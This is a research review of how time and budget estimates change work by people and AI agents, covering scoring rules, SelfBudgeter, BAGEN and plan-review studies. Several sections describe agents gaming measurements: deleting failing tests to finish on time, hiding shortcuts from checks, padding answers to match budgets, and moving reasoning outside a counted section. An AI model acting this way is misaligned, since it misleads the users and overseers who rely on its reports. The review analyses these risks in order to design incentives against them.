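In premature sign-off, an auditor marks a required step as complete without finishing it or recording the omission. This is overclaiming, and it does damage because others rely on the record. Auditors can also take ordinary shortcuts, such as accepting weak explanations from the client or examining fewer documents than they should. Or they can do all of the work but report only some of the hours, so that the budget appears to have been enough. Otley and Pierce, who surveyed senior audit staff at large firms in Ireland in the 1990s, found more of this behavior where staff considered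 their budgets harder to meet. Such surveys rely on people admitting misconduct and can't establish that tight budgets caused it.

Unreported hours do lasting harm because firms often base the next budget on the last one. If an audit takes 100 hours and the staff report 80, next year's team may get 80 hours for the same work. If an agent's final reports understate its working time, and later estimates draw on those reports instead of the logs, the estimates will also become too low.

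### Software estimates that changed the work

In the 1980s, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a software project and concluded that a different estimate creates a different project. The simulated staff used up the slack in a generous schedule, and they worked harder and wasted less time under a tight one. A high estimate could therefore look accurate afterward because the work had expanded to fit it. Claude Opus 4.8's predicted and actual times on ProgramBench may match closely for the same reason. But Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built these reactions into their model, so the simulation shows what would happen if teams reacted this way, not that real teams do.

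*Impact of effort estimates on software project work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) examines real software work and is probably the closest human counterpart to the question about agents. In its experiments, low estimates led programmers to spend less effort and make more errors than realistic ones did. An early number could also pull an estimate toward it, even when the estimators had been told to ignore it.

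The case studies suggest that when an estimate was too low, teams with incomplete requirements and a strong concern for cost tended to adjust the work to fit it, while teams with clear requirements and a strong concern for quality tended to overrun. Vague requirements make it easier to do less without breaking an explicit promise. A migration with a full test suite is fairly well specified, so on this evidence an agent that is running late should overrun more often than it cuts corners. A request to "review these files and summarize the risks" leaves much more room to cut corners.

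Time limits don't always change how long people work. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) gave 116 people the same jigsaw puzzle and randomly assigned them a 5-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit. Participants received the same pay however long they took and could leave once they finished.

| Time limit | Average time taken | Average time predicted by others |
|---|---|---|
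| 5 minutes | 2.24 min | 3.49 min |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 min | 6.89 min |
| None | 2.23 min | – |

The differences in working time were small enough to be due to chance. The limits had a much larger effect on the predictions, which came from separate participants who could earn up to $1 for accuracy. They knew the limits were random but still expected people to take almost twice as long under the longer one. Goswami and Urminsky argue that people learn to associate long deadlines with big jobs and then apply that association where it doesn't hold.

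The deadline in subaud's follow-up experiment also changed agents' predictions much more than their working time. But the limits in both experiments were so generous that nobody had to hurry. The workers also couldn't finish the puzzle with a wrong solution, so they couldn't trade quality for speed.

### Numbers that people set themselves

In nearly all of this research, the people doing the work did not set the number themselves. Experimenters set the puzzle goals and time limits, accounting firms set the audit budgets, and Abdel-Hamid and Madnick entered the schedules into their simulation. Staw's students made the first choice of division themselves, but they never predicted how well it would do. There is much less evidence about people who miss a number they set themselves.

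*Motivated to disengage*, a study of goal commitment and ethics, argues that the prospect of a reward doesn't fully explain why people cheat to reach goals. It emphasizes commitment to the goal itself and moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why the usual rules don't apply. It mentions students who cheat in pursuit of high personal goals. But a student who wants an A is pursuing a goal and gains from reaching it, whereas an agent's 60-minute estimate begins as a prediction.

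Self-imposed deadlines can also improve work. In a 2002 study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, people who proofread three texts found more errors if they chose their own deadlines than if everything was due at the end. People given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters found the most. The deadlines helped because they limited procrastination, and participants paid a penalty for missing them. Agents usually start work at once and face no penalty for missing an estimate, so neither the benefit nor the pressure applies directly to them.

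### Which human causes agents share

Any prediction about agents depends on which causes of human behavior have a counterpart in a language model.

An agent isn't paid for finishing within 60 minutes. The nearest counterpart to pay is the reward its attempts received in training. A salesperson who invents a sale expects a bonus, but a trained model can repeat a habit that once scored well without expecting anything. If graders rewarded reports that looked complete, the agent could write one at minute 60 with the work unfinished, even though nothing in that run depends on meeting the estimate.

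An auditor who goes over budget may harm their reputation with managers they will work for again next year. An agent typically starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so a missed estimate can't harm its reputation in later jobs unless the developer has given it a memory or a record of past performance. But a prompt can give an agent a reputation to protect. Barkett and colleagues did this with the loyal executive, and a developer might do it by accident with a line such as "you are a senior engineer who never misses a deadline".

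The self-justification explanation assumes that people dislike having been wrong. Both experiments that tested for something similar in models found no sign of it. Barkett and colleagues' model allocated slightly less to its own failing choice than to an inherited one, and Xiao and Yu's agents were no more likely to stick with failed work when it was described as their own. These results are the strongest reason to doubt that an agent would cut corners simply because the estimate was its own, but they don't settle the question because neither experiment involved a stated number.

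A tired auditor who signs off early can go home sooner, while working unreported hours takes up the auditor's free time. An agent has no free time to lose, but if its developer has trained it to use less computing power, as Bengio suggested, a low estimate might give it a convenient reason to stop.

Some human biases come from the information people are given and don't require a personal stake. Goswami and Urminsky's participants treated a time limit as a clue to the size of the job, and irrelevant numbers influenced programmers' estimates in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiments. Everything a language model writes depends on the text in its context, so these biases are the most likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent anchored by its own low estimate would finish on time and report no trouble, so the user would have no reason to suspect that the estimate had changed the work.

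## Rewarding estimates when the estimator also does the work

A developer who wants better estimates from an agent might reward accurate ones, during training or when choosing between agents. Rewarding accuracy works for weather forecasters because they can't change the weather. But an agent that does the work it forecasts can also earn the reward by making the work fit the estimate.

A common penalty for an inaccurate forecast is the squared error, (c − e)², where e is the estimated time and c is the actual time, both in minutes. If the forecaster can't influence c, it minimizes its expected penalty by honestly reporting the average value it expects for c. Suppose instead that the agent on the library migration has estimated 60 minutes and controls when it stops.

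| Time the job needs | What the agent does | Actual time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 min | Finishes properly | 90 min | 900 |
| 90 min | Leaves out 30 minutes of work | 60 min | 0 |
| 40 min | Stops when the work is done | 40 min | 400 |
| 40 min | Stretches the work by 20 minutes | 60 min | 0 |

The agent gets a perfect score for cutting the long job or stretching the short one, and a penalty for doing either job properly. It also has a reason to estimate high, since stretching a job is easier than compressing it. Inflating an estimate and stretching the work to fill it are both forms of padding.

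*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring forecasts assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. Some researchers have dropped it. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment schemes that don't reward harmful actions by forecasters who can influence events. They found that such schemes exist but can cost far more than ordinary ones when there are many forecasters.

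### SelfBudgeter

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, trained models to state their own token budget for a mathematics question and then answer within about that many tokens. TALE-EP, described earlier, also used a model's own budget but relied on prompts alone. The task in *SelfBudgeter* is a single written answer rather than agent work.

The training reward has three parts:

- **Format.** A response without the required layout scores −1 and earns nothing else.
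- **Size of the budget.** The model loses 0.4 if its budget is larger than the number of tokens the original model needed to answer the question correctly. If the original model got the question wrong, any budget is acceptable.
- **Match.** A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how its length compares with the budget.

The match score uses a tolerance α. If the answer's length ℓ differs from the budget b by more than αb, the answer gets the lowest score in its range. Otherwise the score is

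s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½[1 + cos(π|ℓ − ℓ*| / 2αb)]

where s_min and s_max are the ends of the range and ℓ* is the length that scores best. For correct answers, ℓ* is the short end of the tolerance band, (1 − α)b, to discourage unnecessary text. For wrong answers it is the long end, (1 + α)b, to encourage more reasoning. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the match scores are as follows.

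| Answer length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 900 tokens | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,100 tokens | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,500 tokens | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A correct answer of 500 tokens thus scores no better than one of 1,500. The model could double its score by padding the answer to 900 tokens or by stating a budget of about 550. This penalty for finishing early applies only in about the last 15 percent of training, because Li and colleagues lowered α steadily from 6 to 0.1, and no answer is short enough to fall outside the band until α drops below 1.

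They chose this schedule because fixed tolerances caused problems. With a fairly loose fixed tolerance, the model first learned to match its budgets to its answers and then began to inflate them, so that its answers fell near the short end of the band, where correct answers score best. With a tight fixed tolerance of 0.2, the model shortened its work too much. Its answers to competition problems averaged 1,546 tokens and 10 percent were correct, compared with 4,288 tokens and 21.1 percent under the gradual schedule.

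### Keeping correct answers ahead of wrong ones

Li and colleagues chose the values so that any correct answer in the required format outscores any wrong one. The worst correct answer, which has an oversized budget and misses it, scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while the best wrong answer scores 0.

Without this condition, wrong answers could score up to 0.8. Suppose a model with a budget of 1,000 tokens has used 1,100 and still has no solution. It would score 0.8 if it stopped there with a wrong answer, but only 0.5 if it continued to 1,500 tokens and got the answer right. Training would then teach the model to stop near its budget even without a solution. With the actual values, stopping scores 0 and continuing to the right answer scores 0.5, so finding the answer is better.

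The condition doesn't fully protect quality, because a model often can't tell whether more work will lead to the right answer. Suppose a guess at 1,100 tokens has a 20 percent chance of being right and continuing to 1,500 would raise the chance to 50 percent. The expected score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1 for guessing and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0 for continuing. The reward therefore favors guessing, even though continuing is more likely to produce a correct answer.

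### What the training achieved

Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small by current standards.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, before → after | Average tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, grade-school problems | 73.1% → 84.1% | 2,865 → 1,232 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 74.9% → 78.5% | 5,327 → 2,327 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 competition | 22.2% → 21.1% | 14,444 → 4,288 |
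| 7B, grade-school problems | 87.1% → 90.3% | 1,918 → 991 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 86.7% → 86.9% | 5,387 → 2,667 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 competition | 28.9% → 30.0% | 22,159 → 12,242 |

The smaller model's answers became 61 percent shorter on average and the larger model's 48 percent shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. The competition has only 30 problems, and the researchers ran each one three times, so each change in accuracy there amounts to one answer out of 90.

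The budget accounts for only part of this. When Li and colleagues rewarded the smaller model only for format and correctness, it did just as well on grade-school problems, getting 84.6 percent correct with 1,258 tokens. The budget made more difference on competition problems, where the model without budget rewards used 11,095 tokens for about the same accuracy.

Keeping close to its budget didn't mean a model answered more questions correctly, either. One early version, first trained on answers to grade-school problems, stayed within 50 percent of its budget on 95.8 percent of MATH questions and answered 63.5 percent correctly. Another, first trained on long answers to difficult problems, stayed within that range on only 78.4 percent but answered 74.2 percent correctly.

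SelfBudgeter trains a model to follow the number in its budget field, whether the model or a user put it there. When a user fills in the field before the model answers, the model uses that number as it would its own, giving longer answers for larger budgets. The results therefore don't show that models follow a number because they issued it themselves.

### Later training methods

Among the 2026 successors, *ROI-Reasoning* is closest to SelfBudgeter in having the model judge in advance how much computation a problem will need. Before solving a problem, the model decides whether to attempt it and how much computation to save for later ones. SelfBudgeter's model can't decline a problem. In most other work, the developer or user sets the budget, so the results are about assigned budgets.

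*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the squared-error penalty. For an answer of length ℓ and an assigned budget B, the length reward is 1 − γ[(B − ℓ)/B]², with a minimum of zero. The factor γ is 1 for answers under budget and 16 for answers over it. An answer that uses two-thirds of its budget earns 89 percent of the length reward, and one that runs over by a quarter earns none. Length makes up only 15 percent of the total reward and correctness 70 percent, so a wrong answer of perfect length can't outscore a correct one in the same format. To discourage padding, Wen and colleagues also gave the model training examples in which the answer usually ended before the budget ran out.

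In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), the reward is accuracy multiplied by a score for staying within the length budget, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. Early in training, the model still got around the limit by closing its reasoning section and continuing to reason in the final answer, which the length count didn't include. An agent whose reward depends on a time estimate might similarly move work somewhere that isn't timed, such as a background process or a follow-up task.

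Tight assigned budgets can also reduce quality. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a soft budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of a small model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy from 60.4 to 52.9 percent. Without a length penalty, accuracy was 61.7 percent, but about a third of the reasoning traces hit the 4,096-token limit without finishing. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) likewise found the lowest accuracy at the tightest budget and attributed it to incomplete reasoning. These models lost some accuracy by using fewer tokens, whereas SelfBudgeter mostly removed unhelpful text.

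### People paid for accurate estimates

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), in *Hidden inefficiency*, tested how people respond when their pay depends on the accuracy of their own estimates. They expected people to pad their estimates and then slow down to match them. 198 participants in Sydney estimated how long they would need to mark every letter S in five tables of S's and 5's, and then did the task. They could click a button to see the elapsed time. Each participant completed three rounds. For 116 of them, pay alternated between rewarding only accurate estimates and rewarding both accurate estimates and speed. The others had the same pay scheme in every round.

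Pay for accuracy started at 20 Australian dollars and fell by 10 cents for every second of difference between the estimate and the actual time. Pay for speed was 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds taken, so finishing in five minutes earned 10 dollars. Some participants received a flat fee instead. The table shows averages for the third round, when everyone had some practice.

| Pay depended on | Estimate | Actual time | Each of the first four tables | Last table | Clock checks |
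|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 329 s | 343 s | 61 s | 99 s | 5 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 s | 312 s | 58 s | 80 s | 2 |
| Speed | 277 s | 286 s | 56 s | 63 s | 0 |
| Neither | 373 s | 319 s | 62 s | 70 s | 0 |

The clearest evidence of stretching comes from the fifth and last table. People paid only for accuracy finished the first four tables about as fast as people on a flat fee, then spent much longer on the fifth while checking the clock. One participant expected to need about six minutes and deliberately allowed eight.

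In the rounds that paid for accuracy, leaving out the speed pay raised estimates by 51 seconds and working time by 24 seconds, but made no detectable difference to how closely the two matched. Speed pay lowered both even though it was too small to make finishing before the estimate worthwhile. At five minutes, finishing one second sooner earned about 3 cents in speed pay but cost 10 cents in accuracy pay if the estimate stayed the same. Lowering the estimate by a second as well avoided that loss, so the speed pay encouraged people to give lower estimates and then meet them.

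The evidence that paying for accuracy inflates estimates is weaker. People paid a flat fee gave even higher estimates, so paying for accuracy didn't push estimates above what people would have given without it. The flat-fee group also spent the least time estimating, which suggests their high estimates were careless rather than strategic.

The experiment could detect stretching but not corner-cutting, because the software accepted a table only when every cell was right. In an earlier version of the paper, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2020) cite a warning by Jørgensen and Sjøberg that rewarding accurate estimates might reduce quality. Most agent work leaves more room for lower quality than these tables did.

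### A rule with three rates

Squared error penalizes early and late finishes equally, but a rule from Soviet economic planning treated falling short of a production target differently from exceeding it. Factory managers used to understate how much they could produce, because a low target made their bonus easier to earn. Under a reform introduced in 1971, managers chose their own targets and got a larger planned bonus for a higher one. They earned a little more for exceeding the target and lost a larger amount for each unit they fell short. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman worked out which target such a manager should choose and suggested using the same idea for cost estimates by government contractors.

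For an agent with estimate e and actual cost c, the rule becomes:

- penalty = βe + γ(c − e), if the job runs over the estimate
- penalty = βe − α(e − c), if it doesn't

The three rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Take α = 0.5, β = 1 and γ = 3, and suppose the agent knows that the migration will take exactly 60 minutes. The honest estimate of 60 gives the lowest penalty, which is 60. An estimate of 50 gives 50 + 3 × 10 = 80, and an estimate of 70 gives 70 − 0.5 × 10 = 65.

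If the agent is uncertain, let F(e) be the probability that the job costs no more than e. Raising the estimate by one minute adds β to the penalty. It also saves γ if the job runs over and α if it doesn't. The expected change is therefore

β − γ[1 − F(e)] − αF(e)

The best estimate is the one at which this equals zero:

F(e) = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the rates above, this is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, the 80th percentile. If eight out of ten such migrations take no more than 60 minutes, the agent minimizes its expected penalty by estimating 60 minutes. Weitzman also shows that managers who dislike risk choose safer targets, which for costs means higher estimates.

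Unlike squared error, this rule gives the agent no reason to stretch a short job. Each minute adds 0.5 points to the penalty up to the estimate and 3 points after it, so extending a 40-minute migration to fill a 60-minute estimate adds 10 points. But the higher rate makes a shortcut much more tempting once the agent passes its own estimate. If it reaches minute 60 with 20 minutes of work left, finishing properly adds 60 points. Had it estimated 80 minutes, the same work would have added 10.

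### When the agent plans to cut corners

Shortcuts can also change the estimate. Weitzman considers a producer who can make up a shortfall with extra effort. If the effort costs less per unit than the penalty γ, the producer always does so, and that cost replaces γ in the formula.

An agent could make up lost time with shortcuts instead. Suppose each minute it saves this way adds 1.5 points in expected penalties for getting caught. That is less than 3, so it takes shortcuts whenever it would otherwise run late. Its best estimate is now at (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, the median time for doing the job properly. The agent then cuts corners on half of its jobs and never misses an estimate. If the expected penalty is less than 1 point per minute saved, its best strategy is to give the lowest estimate it can and cut the work to fit.

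Weitzman considers it an advantage that output stays closer to the target, because planners can rely on it. This makes sense in his model, where managers meet their targets through real effort and the mix of products is fixed. If an agent can change what it delivers, staying close to the target may be a sign that it left out some of the work.

A developer can reduce the temptation without changing the percentile. Rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.4 also give the 80th percentile, but the penalty for each additional minute rises by only 0.5 at the estimate, instead of 2.5. The penalty for a careless estimate also shrinks by a factor of five. If all three rates equal 1, the total penalty is e + (c − e) = c, which doesn't depend on the estimate. This removes the jump at the estimate, but also any reward for estimating honestly.

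Weitzman recommends basing the rates on real costs and benefits. A high γ makes sense if other people have scheduled a release around the agent's estimate and a surprise delay would cause them serious problems. If a user is just curious how long the job will take, a high γ creates pressure for no good reason.

### Pay that ignores the estimate

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that companies should stop using budgets and targets to decide pay and promotion. Managers with a bonus at stake lie to get an easy target and then manipulate results to reach it. To book sales in time, managers at one manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at great expense. At another company, a sales executive understated his demand forecast so that he could easily beat it, and his region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday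 season.

Jensen's remedy is to pay managers the same amount for each unit of performance, regardless of the target. For an agent, this could mean deducting one point per minute whatever its estimate, as in the case of three equal rates. Managers could still use budgets for planning, and Jensen expects the budgets to be more honest because managers would no longer gain anything by lying.

But removing the reason to lie doesn't give anyone a reason to estimate carefully. Of the groups Lorko and colleagues studied, the one paid only for speed comes closest to Jensen's proposal, because its members' estimates didn't affect their pay. They finished fastest, but in the third round their estimates were off by 58 seconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for the group paid only for accuracy. Part of that gap arose because the accuracy group paced their work to match their estimates, so it overstates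 how much better they were at forecasting.

A goal can create pressure to overstate results even when no money depends on it. In a word-puzzle experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, cited by Jensen, people who had nearly reached an unpaid goal overstated their results 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for those told to do their best and 48 percent for those paid to reach the goal.

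Jensen also acknowledges evidence that goals improve performance, by an average of 16 percent in one survey of real organizations. He believes the harm from manipulation usually outweighs this benefit, but he calls this a guess and says good statistical evidence is lacking.

### Scoring a separate forecaster

If one agent makes the forecast and another does the work, a developer can reward each for its own job. The worker's reward falls by the same amount for every minute it takes, with no sudden drop at the estimate. The forecaster is scored with the three-rate penalty or the squared error, and can't improve its score by changing the work. Lorko and colleagues likewise suggest that managers could have different people plan and carry out a project. Replaying recorded runs, as the BAGEN benchmark does, separates the two jobs more completely, because the run is already over when the forecaster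 makes its prediction.

The separation fails if the forecast reaches the worker. If the worker treats any number it sees as a target and can make the migration last 60 or 80 minutes, a forecast of either length would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a prediction a fixed point, because it matches what the forecaster believes once the prediction has been made. They show that when predictions influence outcomes, the prediction with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scores that bring the top-scoring prediction as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, as most forecasts of time or cost have. Chan (2022), in *Scoring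 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a class of scores for yes-or-no predictions that uses audits to remove the reward for manipulation.

A forecaster can also influence the work through the user. If the user asks how long two versions of the migration would take and picks one based on the answers, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to promote the more predictable version. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that scoring several forecasters against one another, so that one gains only what the others lose, can remove this incentive. For a single migration, it is simpler to choose the approach before asking for a forecast and to keep the forecast from the worker.

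### Why quality needs its own score

The squared error, the three-rate rule and straight-line pay all depend only on the estimate and the time or money actually spent. For the same estimate, an agent that finishes a migration at minute 60 by deleting the failing tests gets the same score as one that finishes at minute 60 with everything working. Separating the forecaster from the worker doesn't change this. Straight-line pay removes the extra incentive to cut corners to meet the estimate, but it still rewards the worker for every minute saved by skipping work. Jensen likewise notes that managers under straight-line pay can still inflate their results if nobody checks them.

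SelfBudgeter could score every correct answer above every wrong one because the researchers knew the answers to the mathematics questions. For a migration, the developer needs a check that the agent can't edit, such as hidden tests, and a reward for passing it that outweighs the time a shortcut saves. Suppose the job needs 90 minutes, the agent estimated 60, and a shortcut would let it finish in 60. The shortcut saves 30 points under a flat penalty of one point per minute and 90 points under the three-rate rule. If the check catches half of all shortcuts, the reward must be more than 60 points under the flat penalty and more than 180 under the three-rate rule. No reward is large enough to deter a shortcut that the check can't detect.

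The agent also needs a good reason to admit that it hasn't finished. If passing the check earns 200 points and half of all hidden shortcuts get through, hiding one earns 100 points on average. If an openly incomplete migration earns nothing, the agent scores better by hiding the shortcut. To change that, the developer would have to give honest partial work more than 100 points, deduct points when the check catches a hidden shortcut, or improve the check.

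## Ranges, revisions and independent checks

Most users can't change the rewards that shaped their agent in training, but they can change what they ask it for, when they ask again, and who decides that the work is finished. Any of these changes could stop an estimate from leading to a shortcut. That happens only if all four of these conditions hold: the estimate is too low, the agent notices that it is late, it treats the estimate as binding, and a shortcut seems preferable to admitting that it is late. Researchers have tried several designs that might prevent one of these conditions, but never on agents that were late by their own estimates.

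### Asking for a new range at every turn

A single-number estimate doesn't show how uncertain the agent is, and it goes out of date as soon as something goes wrong. If the agent gave a range and revised it while working, it could raise a low estimate before that estimate led it to cut corners.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents make such forecasts. They recorded agents at work, then replayed each recording, stopping at every turn except the last. At each stop, they told the same model how much it had used so far and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a lower and an upper bound or say the task was impossible.

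The experiments covered five models and four kinds of task. In Sokoban, a puzzle where a bad push can be irreversible, the agent has a budget of 2,500 tokens to push two boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it has 3,500 tokens to answer questions by searching documents. On SWE-bench, it has up to 160 turns to fix each software issue. In Warehouse, the agent runs a company's stock and finances for 24 simulated weeks, within limits on money, time and storage space.

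When a range missed the true remainder, it was more often too low than too high, in all 20 combinations of model and task and at every stage of the runs. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the ranges contained the true figure less than half the time. On SWE-bench, the task closest to the library migration, the best result was 44.3 percent, from GPT-5.2 Instant. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most issues there, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30.3 percent of the time.

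The score that Lin and colleagues gave each range also depended on its width:

score = max(0, 1 − width / true remainder), if the range contains the true remainder, and 0 if it doesn't

If 30 minutes of work remain, a range of 25 to 35 minutes scores 0.67. A range of 15 to 45 minutes is as wide as the remaining time, so it scores zero, the same as a range that misses the actual time. This scoring makes sense for comparing forecasters, but a user planning an afternoon would probably prefer the wide range to a narrow one that misses.

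Training can move a model along this trade-off. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Sokoban forecasts. Before training, its ranges contained the true remainder 10.5 percent of the time. After supervised examples and reinforcement learning, they contained it 47 percent of the time, and their midpoints were typically off by 28 percent. Training on examples with much wider ranges raised coverage above 90 percent, but the midpoints were then off by 170 percent.

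The 47 percent applies only to Sokoban. With separate training, the same model reached 56.7 percent on Search-R1 and 78.5 percent for spending in Warehouse. On SWE-bench it reached zero, and barely half of its answers had the right format. Forecasters trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward on another, so a developer would probably need to train the forecaster on the kind of work the agent will do.

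Asking a model for a new forecast during the run adds information. Half of the Warehouse targets were out of reach, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 33.3 percent on Lin and colleagues' feasibility score. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 got exactly that score on the first turn. Over all turns, the five models scored between 60.8 and 67.0 percent. But on SWE-bench, including the later forecasts raised the scores of three models and lowered those of the other two, so the latest forecast isn't always the best.

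A harness can check an agent's estimate without calling the model, by calculating what would happen if the agent kept spending at its average rate so far. Lin and colleagues compared this calculation with the models' predictions for Warehouse. The models usually predicted storage use more accurately, especially early in the run, but the calculation was often as accurate for total spending.

### Ending runs that are going to fail

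Letting an agent answer "impossible" gives it an easy way to admit failure, which weakens the fourth link. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each recorded run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens that the models spent on failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
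|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |

The last column is the share of forecasts during successful runs that wrongly said "impossible".

The savings look surprisingly large given that most warnings came late. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and the rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. The savings can still be large because a single "impossible" ends a run, even if the next forecast would have been "feasible", and because long runs contribute more tokens to the total. Savings were near zero on Search-R1, where most runs were too short for a warning to help.

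An agent might also behave differently once it knows that answering "impossible" will end its run. Many agents already stop with most of their budget unused, and having that answer available could make them more likely to give up. Nobody asked the recorded agents to forecast while they were working, so *BAGEN* can't show how often this would happen.

### Releasing an agent from an old number

Revising an estimate helps only if the agent then stops trying to meet the old one. But if the agent has promised to finish by minute 60, only the user, or someone authorized by the user or the operator, can agree to a later time.

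In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply this rule in a simulated company chat. An employee asks a shared assistant to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant, in a scripted reply, promises to do it. Someone then cancels the request: the employee, the employee's manager or named delegate, another colleague, or a bot.

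The smaller models tended to carry out canceled promises. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 69 percent of the promises that the employee had directly canceled. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then book the room anyway when the agenda became final a few turns later. Larger models rarely did this, but they obeyed people who had no right to cancel. When a colleague told the model not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent.

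Either mistake could affect the migration. If the user writes "take the time you need" at minute 30, an agent that loses track of the message might still rush at minute 55. If a colleague remarks that a rough version will do, the agent might drop requirements that the user still wants.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request raised Sol's overall accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The policy didn't fix the smaller models' errors; they needed a record of what had happened to each promise. A note naming the person the assistant owed the promise to made three of the models more likely to act on canceled promises, because it still described the promise as open. A note that also recorded the cancellation reduced the error for most models.

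Wei and colleagues then let five models keep such a record themselves. Without the policy, the models recorded cancellations from unauthorized people as valid in 42 to 85 percent of the relevant runs. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49 percent with the policy alone to 83 percent with both the policy and the record. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 40 percent.

For the migration, a useful entry would read "60 minutes, replaced at minute 50 with the user's agreement". The harness should also keep this entry when it summarizes the conversation. But the promises in this study were about actions rather than numbers, and canceling a room is simpler than changing a deadline from 60 minutes to 90.

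An agent might also ask for more time or tokens, but harness designers shouldn't rely on this. Ramp Labs' coding agents had a tool for requesting more budget and never used it.

### Agreeing on the work before it starts

An agent can leave out a requirement more easily if nobody wrote it down. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code, proposes a plan as ordinary chat text and waits for approval. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a system that turns this plan into a structured document. The document lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for them, what is out of scope, and how to tell whether each phase is complete. Each completion criterion either names a command that tests whether it is met or leaves that to a person's judgment. The developer can comment on any part before accepting the plan, and the agent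 then works alone.

Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with their agent's own plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and the researchers traced the requests developers had added during review.

| | Own plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
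| Requests for tests, completion criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Test cases added per run | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Time for implementation | 15.0 min | 21.7 min |
| Cost of implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in their own plan mode concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. A hurried agent would also find these easy to drop, because the program can look finished without them. Waypoint acts on the fourth link. If every requirement has its own entry, an agent that skips one must leave a visible gap or write a false record, whereas it could simply omit the requirement from an ordinary report.

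The comparison of commitments is only suggestive. The developers asked for different things in the two conditions, and Felder and colleagues tested the package as a whole, which also included an instruction for the agent to record evidence as it worked. The agent wrote those records itself, so they aren't an independent check. The agents also didn't give time estimates.

The study also shows that passing even an independent test suite doesn't prove that an agent finished the job. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 that agents produced without any plan. One of them included only the server-side work and lacked the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, which the tests didn't cover.

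Plan review can also become a formality. In interviews before the study, one practitioner said that repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing "Enter". A protocol with a checkpoint every five minutes would encourage the same habit.

### Caps that pause the run

An agent has much less reason to hurry if it expects a cap to pause its run rather than end it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, demonstrates a spending cap that stops the agent but keeps its files and conversation. In the demonstration, an agent writing a market report had a cap of 10 cents. It went over the cap and paused at 12 cents because the platform checks the total only between calls to the model. By then it had made 11 tool calls and written none of the report. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

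The agent had reached the cap after spending about 7 percent of what the job needed. If the cap had ended the run, the user would have paid 12 cents for unfinished work. The cap also counts what subagents spend, so an agent can't get around it by passing work to them. The run was one demonstration of a product feature, with no comparison of the quality of the work with and without a pause. An agent that doesn't know its work will be kept during the pause may still hurry, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it believed its context window was nearly full.

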